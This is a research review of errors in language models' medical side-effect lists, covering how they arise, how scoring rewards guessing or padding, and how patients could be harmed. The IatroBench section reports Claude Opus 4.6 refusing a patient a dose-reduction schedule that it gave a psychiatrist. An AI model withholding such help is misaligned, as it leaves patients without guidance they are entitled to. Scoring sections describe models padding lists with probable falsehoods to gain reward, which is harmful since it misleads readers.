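Medical texts also cover drugs' uses better than their safety limits. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, took three indications (conditions a drug treats) and three contraindications (conditions that make it unsafe to take) for each of 574 drugs. They then searched the drug's Wikipedia article and 40 research abstracts for each condition. They found 29.0% of the indications and 15.9% of the contraindications. The gap can't arise from famous drugs having longer articles, because the same texts were searched for a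 drug's indications and its contraindications.

Official American drug labels had almost no such gap. For the 472 drugs that had a label, the labels listed 23.7% of the indications and 22.9% of the contraindications. The contraindications are therefore available in writing, but general texts often leave them out.

As models grew larger, their knowledge of what drugs treat improved much more than their knowledge of when drugs should not be used. Rayeed and colleagues tested five versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on questions with five possible answers, where guessing would give 20% accuracy. From the smallest version to the largest, accuracy on indications rose by 18.3 points, from 31.5% to 49.8%. Accuracy on contraindications rose by only 5.0 points and never exceeded 27.2%.

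Poor coverage doesn't explain the whole difference. Even when the fact appeared in Wikipedia, the largest version answered 84.2% of questions about indications correctly but only 40.0% of those about contraindications. Rayeed and colleagues suggest this is because articles state a drug's uses at the start and put its warnings in long lists. If so, the same problem could affect side effects, which texts often put in long lists too.

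Contraindications are only a proxy for side effects. The antibiotic ciprofloxacin is unsafe for people with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, but this is a reason for those people to avoid the drug, not an effect it has on most people who take it. Articles about drugs often have a section on side effects, so texts may cover them much better than contraindications. Radiotherapy is not a drug, and choosing among five answers is easier than recalling one. Developers also keep their training texts secret, so the link between Wikipedia's coverage and the models' knowledge is a correlation.

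Kalai and colleagues give a mathematical reason why rare facts cause errors. A base model has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, it should answer at least about 20% of birthday questions falsely. The result assumes that the facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays. Side effects of breast radiotherapy appear in many texts and follow the anatomy of the chest, so this argument does little to explain why a model would wrongly list cystitis.

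### How a pelvic side effect could enter a breast list

A model that lists cystitis as a side effect of breast radiotherapy may well have the relevant knowledge. It might answer no if asked directly whether radiotherapy to the breast can inflame the bladder, so the error could come from the way it produces lists.

Yan and Jia traced this process in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, each of which has 32 layers. They converted the output of individual layers into scores for possible next words, which shows the layer at which an answer gains or loses ground. For a request to name three cities in a country, the process works as follows:

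1. In the middle layers, attention, which carries information from one position in the text to another, copies the name of the country to the position where the next word will appear.
2. The feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, use the country's name to raise the scores of all three cities, including any the model has already written.
3. From about layer 28, attention to the cities already in the answer lowers their scores. The feed-forward layers make this effect stronger.
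4. In the last layers, scores rise again, especially for cities not yet in the answer, and the model writes the one with the highest score.

Yan and Jia also blocked attention to particular words to see what each contributed. They found that each earlier answer lowers its own score and raises the scores of answers not yet given. After "Beijing", the model is less likely to write "Beijing" again and more likely to write "Shanghai".

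The same process could put a pelvic side effect in a breast list. This is a hypothesis, because Yan and Jia studied only correct lists.

In a request about breast radiotherapy, the word "radiation" may raise the score of cystitis, because many texts about pelvic radiotherapy mention it. The word "breast" should favour effects in the chest, but it may not lower the score of cystitis enough to keep it off the list. The suppression that Yan and Jia found acts on the subject of the question and on earlier answers, so it would not remove an item merely because it was wrong.

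As the list grows, the model runs out of the effects it associates most strongly with the breast, since suppression keeps it from repeating them. The remaining alternatives to cystitis are weaker, so the model becomes more likely to list it. Fatigue and sore skin, which are probably already in the list, also follow pelvic radiotherapy and could raise the score of cystitis further. Once cystitis is in the list, it could raise the score of blood in the urine.

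Chemotherapy is another possible explanation for the error. Cyclophosphamide, a common breast cancer drug, can cause cystitis and blood in the urine. The records in the breast study had a field for earlier cancer treatments, so a model might have listed a real side effect of a drug in the patient's record under the wrong treatment. Seah and colleagues attribute the error to pelvic radiotherapy but don't report testing this alternative.

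An experiment on LLaMA-3.1-8B could distinguish the two explanations. This model is a good choice because it was included in the breast study and is closely related to a model that Yan and Jia analysed.

1. Write a short record of a woman who had radiotherapy to the breast and no chemotherapy. Make a second version with cyclophosphamide added, and a third with surgery in place of radiotherapy.
2. Begin the model's answer with 0, 5, 10 or 15 correct side effects, always leaving out pneumonitis.
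3. Measure the scores of "cystitis" and "pneumonitis" as the next item.
4. Block attention to "radiotherapy", to "breast", to "cyclophosphamide" and to the items already listed, one at a time, and measure the scores again.

If the list mechanism is responsible, cystitis should score high even without chemotherapy in the record, and its score should rise relative to that of pneumonitis as the list gets longer. Blocking "radiotherapy" should lower the score for cystitis, while blocking "breast" should leave it unchanged or raise it. If chemotherapy is responsible, cystitis should score high only when the record includes cyclophosphamide, including when it also includes surgery.

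The request should ask for the names of the conditions without the word "radiation" in front, because Yan and Jia measured only the first token of each answer, and "radiation cystitis" and "radiation dermatitis" begin with the same token. Researchers outside OpenAI could not run the experiment on o4-mini or GPT-5.3, because it requires access to the model's internal calculations.

### Why a model continues or stops

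A model that knows few side effects could write a short list. Rayeed and colleagues provide evidence that models with similar knowledge differ in how often they guess. They gave four models 406 harder questions about contraindications, each with five diseases as options and a sixth option, "Not enough information to tell".

The last column of the table estimates how many questions each model answered correctly without guessing. A random choice among five diseases is wrong four times for every time it is right, so the estimate is the number of correct answers minus a quarter of the number of wrong ones.

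| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer | Estimated known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28.1% | 71.4% | 0.5% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.1% | 24.2% | 50.7% | 19% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33.0% | 64.0% | 3.0% | 17% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 12.8% | 19.7% | 67.5% | 8% |

Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B are about the same size and could apparently answer about the same number of questions without guessing, but OLMo gave more than twice as many wrong answers. The estimates of how many questions they could answer without guessing are rough, because the wrong options were diseases related to the right one, and models may not have chosen among them at random. Even so, the difference in wrong answers is so large that OLMo probably guessed more readily.

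OLMo also gave more correct answers than Qwen, thanks to lucky guesses. A leaderboard that counted only correct answers would rank OLMo higher, despite its many errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests of language models reward guessing in this way. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

Take a test with 100 questions. A model knows 60 of the answers and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others. If it declines to answer those 40 questions, it scores 60 points and makes no errors. If it guesses, it can expect 10 more correct answers and 30 errors. Which choice scores better depends on the penalty for an error:

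| Points lost for each error | Score if the model declines | Expected score if it guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | −20 |
| 9 | 60 | −200 |

Kalai and colleagues propose stating in every question how confident the model must be before it answers. If the required confidence is *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. The penalty is therefore 1 point at 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) Answering then raises the model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above *t*.

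A model writing a side-effect list can decline to guess further by ending the list. Scoring it on recall alone rewards every additional item that might be correct, so its best strategy is never to stop. If it is scored on precision alone, it does best to stop after the item it is most sure of.

F1 lies between these extremes but still rewards many guesses. It equals twice the number of correct items divided by the combined length of the list and the reference. Adding an item therefore raises the expected F1 whenever the item's chance of being correct is more than half the current F1. GPT-5.3 had an F1 of 0.68 in the breast study, so any item with more than a 34% chance of being correct would raise its expected F1. For Gemma, with an F1 of 0.38, the threshold is 19%. Training Gemma to maximise F1 would therefore encourage it to add items that are probably false.

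When Seah and colleagues asked for longer lists, only about 5% of the items Gemma added and 19% of those o4-mini added were correct. Both figures are below the thresholds (19% for Gemma and 33% for o4-mini), which fits the fall in both models' F1 scores.

ListQA penalises false items through F1, but it gives no separate credit for admitting ignorance. Its formatting score also requires at least three items, so a model that knows only two of the answers has to add a third to pass. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran introduced this rule to stop models from doing well with trivially short lists, and every correct answer in their test has at least three items. But a developer who trained a model on the formatting score would teach it to pad its lists.

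The incentive to guess can't by itself explain why models in the breast study differed. Developers generally use the same popular tests, yet Gemma wrote about 8 items and Mistral about 15. The incentive also gives no reason to expect lists as short as Gemma's. Kalai and colleagues support their argument with mathematics and a survey of tests, but they didn't change the scoring and observe how models responded.

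Jha, Mahajan and colleagues ran such an experiment on single answers. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 point, and the reward for "I don't know" varied from one training run to the next. If that reward is *r*, answering pays when the chance of being right is above (1 + *r*) ÷ 2. The results for Qwen-3-4B were:

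| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0.0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

The questions had four possible answers, so even a random guess was right 25% of the time. With a reward of −0.5, "I don't know" could never earn more on average than guessing, and the model stopped using it.

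Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards consistently reduce errors, but this depends on what the trained models are compared with. Before training, the same model with an "I don't know" option answered 65.4% of the questions correctly and 27.3% wrongly. Compared with that, only the highest reward clearly reduced errors, and it also removed about one correct answer for every error it prevented. The test set had only around 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

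The other model, Granite-3.3-2B, reacted much more strongly to the same rewards. With a reward of 0 it declined 78% of the questions, and with 0.3 it declined all of them. Before training it had answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, so declining was often the better choice. The same rewards can therefore produce very different behaviour in models that start with different knowledge. Something similar could have happened to the models in the breast study, though nobody has tested it.

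Rewards can only strengthen behaviour that a model already shows. Before training, Granite answered "I don't know" to open-ended maths problems 0.03% of the time. With almost no such answers to strengthen, training with a reward of −0.25 left the figure at zero. Jha and colleagues had to teach the model to decline first, using examples in which they had replaced 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After further training with a reward of −0.5, it declined 39% of the problems. A model that always writes long lists might likewise need examples of short ones before rewards could teach it when to stop.

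Models may also answer when their internal calculations contain signs that they should decline. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, including LLaMA-3.1-8B, on questions with and without an answer. They took each model's scores for its possible first words and subtracted the highest score of any word that would begin a refusal, such as "Unsure", from the highest score of any other word. A positive result means that the model leans towards answering. The sign matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases.

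The difference tended to be lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information that something was missing. But they still leaned towards answering 27% of these questions, with the share ranging from 11% for Qwen-3.5-9B to 41% for Gemma-3-4B.

Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the components behind this choice. Across the ten models, between 2.0% and 11.8% of components clearly influenced it, with a median of 5.2%. Components that promoted answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that promoted declining, and their effect was often too strong for the later components to reverse.

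Strengthening the late components up to threefold made the models answer fewer unanswerable questions (19.7%, down from 29.6%) but decline more answerable ones (41.5%, up from 32.0%). A small separate program that read the same components made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own scores did, and it reduced unnecessary refusals to 12.7%. The components evidently contain information that the models' final choices don't fully use.

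These results concern whether a model attempts an answer. A request for the side effects of breast radiotherapy has an answer, so a model is right to attempt one. The difficulty comes after each item, when the model must either add another or end the list. Nguyen and colleagues did not study that choice, and they excluded wrong answers to answerable questions.

Researchers could adapt their measurement to lists by comparing, after each item, the score of the token that ends the answer with the score of the token that starts a new line. To separate stopping from knowledge, they would give all five open models in the breast study the same record and the same partial answer, containing eight correct effects. If Gemma were more likely than Mistral to stop at that point, the two would differ in when they stop. The researchers would then prevent both from stopping and check the next ten items,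 where more correct effects would suggest better knowledge. They would count repeats separately, because LLaMA's very long lists may come from a loop rather than a tendency to guess.

### Whether complete lists must contain errors

Mathematicians have proved that some systems cannot produce every valid output without also producing invalid ones. The proof relies on conditions that a side-effect list doesn't meet, so it doesn't show that a model must list false side effects in order to cover all the true ones.

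*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) studies an algorithm that receives random examples from an unknown "language", meaning any infinite set of strings. The only other information available is that the language belongs to a certain collection of candidates. With enough examples, the algorithm should produce nothing outside the language (validity) and be able to produce every string in the language that wasn't among the examples (breadth).

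Suppose, for example, that one candidate language contains all whole numbers, including the negative ones, and the others contain all those from 0 upwards, from −1 upwards, from −2 upwards and so on. The algorithm has seen many examples, the lowest of which is −40, so the language might start at −40 or contain every whole number. If the algorithm produces −41, it may be wrong, but if it never goes below −40, it may leave out infinitely many valid numbers. More examples may lower the boundary, but they can't settle which language is the true one.

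Kalavasis and colleagues prove that this conflict affects every collection in which no algorithm can eventually identify the true language from examples. That includes most collections of interest. Their result covers systems that write one token at a time, as language models do. An algorithm can achieve validity alone for any countable collection, meaning one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In the example, an algorithm that produced only positive numbers would never be wrong, but it would miss all the negative ones.

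Later work shows that a valid algorithm can be broader. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) measures the share of the language that an algorithm eventually produces, instead of requiring full breadth. This share could be zero for earlier algorithms. Kleinberg and Wei constructed an algorithm that, for any countable collection of languages, makes only a finite number of errors and covers at least a fixed positive share.

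*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reports that the guaranteed share has since risen to one half. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the rules give no credit for repeating an example, and the examples may make up the other half of the language. Side-effect lists have no such rule, so a list earns full credit for effects that the model has read about many times.

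Panigrahi and colleagues also studied algorithms that may keep making errors at a limited rate. For some uncountable collections, a higher permitted error rate makes generation possible where a lower one does not. For others, the algorithm covers a share of zero however many errors it is allowed, so accepting more errors doesn't always increase coverage, even in this abstract setting.

The original conflict requires an infinite language because, as Kalavasis and colleagues explain, the algorithm would eventually see every string in a finite one. Breast radiotherapy has only a few dozen recognised side effects, so a program could store the 20 to 30 effects of each treatment and print the right set on request, with a precision and recall of 1.00 against that reference. Writing about errors in general, Kalai and colleagues similarly note that a program makes no false statements if it answers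 a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know".

The conflict also requires that the algorithm see only valid examples. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that it disappears for every countable collection if the algorithm also sees invalid examples labelled as such. Clinicians can supply these for side effects, for example by marking cystitis as wrong for breast treatment and right for pelvic treatment. The theory therefore sets no fixed trade-off between false items and omissions in a side-effect list. A model with better knowledge can produce fewer of both, as GPT-5.3 did compared with LLaMA.

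## How false and missing side effects can harm patients

The harm from a wrong list depends on who reads it and what they do next. A woman who reads the false claim that breast radiotherapy causes cystitis might ignore it, worry or turn down the treatment. Her doctor might order a urine test. Seah and colleagues scored lists but did not follow anyone who used one, and no published study appears to have traced a patient's harm to an error in a model's side-effect list. The evidence on harm comes from drug trials, warning labels and tests of models' medical advice.

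### Symptoms that come from expecting them

Patients who expect a side effect may report it even when the treatment did not cause it. Researchers call this the nocebo effect, the harmful counterpart of the placebo effect.

*Finasteride 5 mg and sexual side effects* (2007) describes a randomised trial in men with an enlarged prostate. All took finasteride for a year without knowing its name. One group heard that the drug may cause erectile dysfunction, lower sex drive and problems with ejaculation, "but these are uncommon". Among the 107 men who finished the trial, 43.6% of those who heard the warning reported at least one of these problems, compared with 15.3% of the others. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly 12 to 45 percentage points.

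The one-sentence warning nearly tripled the share of men who complained of side effects. It was accurate, because finasteride can cause all three effects. The questionnaires couldn't show whether the warning caused the men's problems or led them to notice or admit them.

Other experiments are less consistent. Church, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Nocebo effects in long-term health conditions*, reviewed 13 of them. Four show how much the results vary:

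| What the researchers did | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an intense briefing on the side effects of acupuncture | 152 adults with back pain | 1.31 times as much reporting of side effects, but the interval (0.94 to 1.82) includes no difference |
| Informed some patients about the side effects of their psychiatric drugs | 116 outpatients | The uninformed patients reported more side effects and stopped treatment more often |
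| Asked patients which side effects they expected from chemotherapy | 91 people starting chemotherapy | No clear increase overall, but patients who expected more had worse nausea |
| Described a harmless stimulus as a possible trigger of asthma | 17 adults with asthma | Airway inflammation rose, but symptoms did not clearly change |

The result for psychiatric drugs is contrary to what the nocebo effect would lead us to expect. Patients who did not know about a side effect may have been more alarmed when it appeared. If so, omissions can also lead people to stop treatment. However, the researchers did not randomly assign these patients to groups, so the groups may have differed from the start.

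*The “Are You OK?” Paradox* found that detailed or warning-focused information was consistently associated with more reported symptoms, but *Minimizing Drug Adverse Events by Informing About the Nocebo Effect* calls the evidence mixed. The experiments in the table fit the second view better. None of Church and colleagues' 13 experiments involved radiotherapy, and the only one limited to breast cancer had 27 women, too few for the planned analysis.

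Nocebo symptoms usually match the effects the patient has heard about, according to *Avoidance of nocebo effects by coincident naming of treatment benefits*. A list that wrongly includes cystitis could therefore make a patient more aware of an ordinary urge to urinate, but expecting cystitis is unlikely to cause blood in her urine. Nobody has tested either possibility with a list written by a model.

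### Symptoms blamed on the wrong cause

A false item can also lead a patient to blame the drug for a symptom she would have had anyway. In one experiment that Church and colleagues reviewed, 690 adults read a scenario about a fictitious drug. Those who blamed a symptom on the drug had 8 times the odds of intending to stop taking it. This is an association between two questionnaire answers, so it doesn't prove that the mistaken belief caused the intention.

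Muscle pain is among the most common reasons patients stop taking statins, the cholesterol drugs. Church and colleagues cite trials suggesting that up to 78% of reported muscle symptoms may come from the nocebo effect. Patients who stop because of these symptoms lose a drug that protects the heart.

Breast radiotherapy is over within weeks, so a woman who develops a symptom a year later has no treatment to stop. However, a false item on her side-effect list could delay her diagnosis. Blood in the urine can come from an infection, a kidney stone or bladder cancer, and it needs prompt examination. If her list wrongly includes it as an effect of radiotherapy, she may wait for it to pass, and a family doctor who relies on the same list may reassure her. This is probably the most serious harm the cystitis error could cause, although it is an inference and no study has recorded such a case.

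The same item could also lead to needless tests. A doctor who takes it seriously might order urine tests for a woman without symptoms and, if the result is ambiguous, a cystoscopy (an examination of the bladder with a camera). Before treatment, a frightening false item might persuade a hesitant patient to refuse radiotherapy, which would make her cancer more likely to return. *Avoidance of nocebo effects* lists postponed and refused treatment among the harms of explaining risks badly, but it concerns conversations with doctors.

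### Lists that are too long to use

Drug labels show how long a side-effect list can get when nobody limits its length. Jon Duke and colleagues analyzed 5,602 American labels from December 2009, according to Psychiatric News' *Drug Labels Suffering From Information Overload*. The average label listed 69.8 side effects, and the longest listed 525. Labels listed more side effects for newer drugs than for older ones, and more for the 200 most commonly dispensed drugs than for the rest.

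Three years earlier, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had issued guidelines against listing every reported effect, however rare or minor. Duke and colleagues found no sign that the guidelines had reduced "overwarning". Manufacturers, like hospitals, have a legal reason to keep adding items.

In the breast study, LLaMA-3.1-8B's free-form lists had an estimated 78 items, about as many as the average drug label. Duke and colleagues studied the labels but not how people read them, so the comparison doesn't show how many items a patient can take in. Adding minor effects may make the serious ones seem less alarming, because people tend to average the severity of the items in a list instead of adding it up.

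*Package leaflets of the most consumed medicines in Portugal* cites work suggesting that patients who don't see how often a side effect occurs may overestimate the risk and not take the medicine. About half of the Portuguese leaflets gave frequencies. The lists in the breast study gave none, because the prompt allowed only bullet points without explanation. "Fatigue", which most patients experience, would get one line, the same as "radiation-induced cancer", which is very rare.

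### What the law requires doctors to disclose

An omission matters legally when the patient had a right to know about the missing risk. The British test of material risk comes from the Supreme Court's 2015 judgment in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*. A risk is material if it would matter to a reasonable person, or if the doctor knows or should know that it would matter to the particular patient.

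The case concerned a woman with diabetes whose baby had a 9% to 10% chance of getting stuck at the shoulders during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not mention this, partly because the chance of serious injury to the baby was very small. The court held that percentages alone don't determine whether a risk is material. It also said that doctors don't fulfil their duty by bombarding patients with technical information, so giving a patient a very long list may not meet the test. In the United States, some states require doctors to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know, and others require them to disclose what a reasonable doctor would.

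The part of the British test about the particular patient is hard to build into a reference list. Most patients might think little of the very small risk of nerve damage in the arm, but a violinist could well consider it decisive. A model that omits this risk loses the same small amount of recall for either kind of patient.

Some ethicists would let patients choose to hear less. *The Nocebo Effect* describes "authorized concealment", in which a patient first learns that expectations can cause symptoms and may then agree not to hear about certain side effects. This would apply only to mild, temporary effects, and doctors would still have to disclose serious or lasting ones whatever the patient prefers. This ethical proposal does not replace the legal test.

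If the list omits pericarditis and other heart problems, the woman with cancer in her left breast also has no reason to ask whether she could hold her breath during treatment to protect her heart. A good radiotherapy department will raise this itself, so the omission does harm only if nobody else mentions it.

After treatment ends, there may be fewer people to fill a gap in the list. Pneumonitis tends to appear some months later, when the patient may see only her family doctor. It causes a cough and breathlessness that resemble a chest infection, so a doctor who doesn't know about the risk might prescribe repeated courses of antibiotics when the patient may need steroids. The small models in the breast study often left out late effects.

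Studies of chatbots' answers to patients' questions are the closest to direct evidence, but they also measure the quality of the answers rather than what happened to patients. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026), in *No-Harm-Jury*, cite one in which physicians found 5% to 13% of chatbots' replies to 222 questions unsafe. The table separates findings about models' side-effect lists from findings shown only in other settings.

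| Step towards harm | Models' side-effect lists | Other settings |
|---|---|---|
| The list has a false item or an omission | Shown | Shown for drug information |
| A warning makes patients report the symptom | Not tested | Shown in some trials but not in others |
| A false item leads a patient to refuse treatment | Not tested | Linked to poor explanations by doctors |
| A reader blames the treatment for another illness | Not tested | Suggested by studies of statins and a fictitious drug |
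| An omission leaves consent uninformed | Follows if the risk is material and nobody else mentions it | Established in court |
| An omission delays the diagnosis of a late effect | Not tested | Plausible, since family doctors often report knowing too little about late effects |

### From a list to an alert

A hospital could feed a side-effect list into the software that plans a patient's follow-up after radiotherapy. If the list wrongly includes cystitis, the software might add a yearly question about urinary symptoms, or an alert that attributes blood in a urine test to the radiotherapy. If pericarditis is missing, the software won't flag it as a possible cause when the patient comes in with chest pain. A clinician who reviews the plan can delete the question about urinary symptoms, but nothing on the screen will prompt them to add one about the heart.

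False alerts take up staff's attention, and staff who see too many start to dismiss all alerts, including correct ones. Even an accurate system can produce mostly false alerts if the event it looks for is rare. Zitu, Manne and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy*, describe a system that searched medical records for side effects of cancer treatment. It caught about 95% of the visits with a side effect and passed over about 94% of those without one, but only about 15% of its flags were correct.

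These figures are consistent if about 1.1% of visits involved the side effect. Out of 10,000 visits, 110 would involve it, and the system would flag 105 of them. It would also flag 6% of the other 9,890 visits, or 593. A clinician would have to read 698 flags to find 105 real events. An alert for pericarditis would also produce mostly false alarms, because most chest pain has another cause.

It is less clear how often clinicians ignore such flags. Zitu and colleagues reviewed 19 studies and found that the studies reported override rates inconsistently. None directly checked whether the actions that followed a flag, such as reducing a dose, were correct.

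US regulators rely on clinicians to catch errors in decision support. By law, software for health professionals is not a medical device if it meets four conditions, which Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sets out:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
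4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued on 6 January. In its summary of the earlier version, Covington notes that recommendations should rest on accepted sources such as clinical guidelines, and that developers should put the details relevant to the decision first and avoid overloading the reader. The FDA considers that clinicians may not have time for a proper review when a decision is urgent. The National Law Review adds that developers should describe the software's inputs, methods, validation and limitations in plain language.

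A free-form list in the style of the breast study would do badly on the fourth condition because it gives no source or reason for any item. Sources for each item would help a clinician catch the false item, cystitis, but not the omission of pericarditis. The condition covers the recommendations that the software presents, and a missing item has no basis to review.

According to Covington, the guidance doesn't address AI directly, so it is unclear how a chatbot for clinicians could meet the conditions. The exemption also doesn't cover tools for patients. The FDA says its existing digital health policies still apply to software for patients or caregivers that counts as a device.

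### Harmful errors in medical advice

NOHARM measures how much harm could follow if a doctor followed a model's advice unchanged. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (*First, do NOHARM*, 2025) built it from written questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. They selected 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties (oncology is not one of them), and altered details to protect the patients. Each case also has ten variants with changes that should not affect the right answer.

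The scoring combines a pool of possible actions with expert ratings:

1. Eight models proposed both good and bad actions for every case, 17,278 in all. Physicians merged duplicates with the help of two models, which left 4,249 actions, or about 42 per case.
2. Three physicians independently rated each action from 1 to 9. A doctor should take actions rated 7 or more and avoid those rated 3 or less.
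3. The distance from the middle of the scale sets the severity of an error. Omitting an action rated 9 or recommending one rated 1 is severe, 8 and 2 are moderate, and 7 and 3 are mild. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians agreed.
4. Mild, moderate and severe errors have weights of 1, 8 and 24 in the calculation of precision, recall and F1.

The weights make a large difference to recall. Suppose a case calls for ten actions, of which two are severe to omit (weight 24 each), three moderate (8 each) and five mild (1 each), for a total weight of 77. A plan that omits one of the severe actions has a recall of 53 ÷ 77, or 0.69, while a plan that omits all five mild ones has a recall of 72 ÷ 77, or 0.94. Without weights, the figures would be 0.90 and 0.50. The researchers chose the weights because they gave stable rankings of the models, so the 24-to-1 ratio is not an estimate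 of how much worse severe harm is than mild harm.

Wu and colleagues studied 20 general models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. Potentially severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. Recommending nothing would have been a severe error in 37% of cases, so every system was better than no advice. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, and recall was lower than precision for nearly all models.

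Some of this imbalance may come from the scoring. The automated grader often counted an action as omitted when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model might not treat as part of the question. Precision covers only the recommendations that match an action in the pool, so a harmful recommendation that none of the eight models had proposed does not lower a model's precision. However, the grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another (kappa of 0.80 against 0.78).

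Prompts that asked for complete answers, in either 200 or 500 words, raised the general models' scores but lowered the clinical tools' scores. Wu and colleagues suggest that the clinical tools did worse because their developers had already given them carefully tailored instructions. In the breast study, by contrast, F1 fell for every model asked for 20–30 side effects. The results may differ because a model asked for a complete answer can stop when it runs out of useful advice, while a model given a minimum number of items cannot. Wu and colleagues' weights also heavily reward a model for adding a single action whose omission could cause severe harm.

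### What doctors do with incomplete advice

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study with 101 practising generalists in the United States. Each wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources but no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The order varied between physicians, and the same grader scored the plans.

Physicians scored higher when they were allowed to use AI, but still below the best models alone. Some chose not to use it, and those who did exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages per case. Writing more messages was not associated with better plans. Physicians who used AI also left out many appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or GPT-5.4's.

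The physicians' main measurable failure was therefore to ignore good advice. Wu and colleagues also warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it, because an incomplete answer from a trusted system looks just like a complete one. The worry is reasonable, but the study did not test it separately. Researchers could run a simple test for side effects by asking one group of doctors to write a list unaided, giving another group a model's list without pericarditis, and counting how many doctors in each group include pericarditis.

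Patients may have even more trouble getting a complete answer from a model. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which people who used models did no better than a control group, although the models alone identified the medical condition in 94.9% of cases.

IatroBench looks at what models withhold. Gringras, a physician, wrote 60 scenarios. Six are controls where caution is right, and in the rest the medically useful answer conflicts with a model's likely caution. In one of these, a patient has ten days of the sedative alprazolam left, cannot see a psychiatrist for six weeks and asks how to reduce the dose safely. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give the patient a dose-reduction schedule in all five answers, but gave one every time when a psychiatrist asked about the same situation.

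| | NOHARM | IatroBench |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 100 edited consultations and 1,000 variants | 60 scenarios by one physician |
| Who asks | Doctors | Mostly patients, with some matched questions from doctors |
| Scale of harm | Mild, moderate or severe, weighted 1, 8 and 24 | Omissions from 0 to 4, false or dangerous advice from 0 to 3 |
| Result | Over 80% of severe errors were omissions | Average omission scores of 0.79 to 2.28, against 0.09 to 0.61 for dangerous advice |

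Averaged over five models and 22 matched pairs of questions, the omission score was 0.38 points higher for patients than for doctors. Claude Opus 4.6, which was also one of the models tested, assigned those scores. With Gemini 3 Flash as the scorer, the gap was 0.22 points and came mostly from Llama 4. Two other scorers found smaller gaps that could be due to chance.

The scorers also disagreed about what an omission is. Gemini gave a zero to 86.6% of the answers in which Opus found some harm from omission. Two physicians who used Gemini's scoring rules agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other, or better. Gringras attributes the disagreement to the rules, under which a refusal can't score above 1 if it refers the user to help they can act on.

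A more detailed check suggests that patients would not necessarily get worse side-effect lists than doctors. For actions likely to trigger a model's caution, such as giving a dose schedule, the models covered 68.9% of what patients needed and 82.0% of what doctors needed. For other actions, the figures were 71.2% for patients and 72.9% for doctors. Listing the side effects of radiotherapy seems closer to these other actions, although Gemini has refused to discuss the side effects of some drugs.

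Neither benchmark's error rates apply directly to side-effect lists. Management advice tells someone what to do, so leaving out an urgent referral can harm the patient at once. A missing side effect does harm only if the effect occurs, nobody else has mentioned it and knowing earlier would have helped. False items differ in a similar way, because recommending the wrong drug can injure a patient directly, while listing a false side effect harms only by causing someone fear or a mistaken decision.

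LLaMA's free-form lists had far more unsupported items than omissions, whereas omissions were much more common in NOHARM. NOHARM's severity weights would transfer to side-effect lists better than its results, because clinicians could rate every effect in a reference list the same way.

### When to include a doubtful item

A tool builder can turn the two kinds of harm into a rule for each item. Let *p* be the probability that the treatment can cause the effect. If the tool lists a real effect, the reader gains a benefit *b* compared with leaving it out. If it lists a false one, the reader bears a cost *c*. The expected gain from listing the item is:

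*p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *c*

The tool should list a side effect when the expected benefit of listing it exceeds the expected harm. This happens when its probability, *p*, is greater than *c* ÷ (*c* + *b*), where *c* is the harm of listing a false item and *b* is the benefit of listing a true one. If the harm and benefit are equal, the threshold is 0.50. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 0.10.

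It is easy to confuse *p*, the probability that a treatment can cause an effect, with how often the effect occurs. Pericarditis is rare after modern breast radiotherapy, but doctors are nearly certain that radiotherapy can cause it, so *p* is close to 1. Its rarity should be counted in *b*, because a warning helps only the few patients who develop it.

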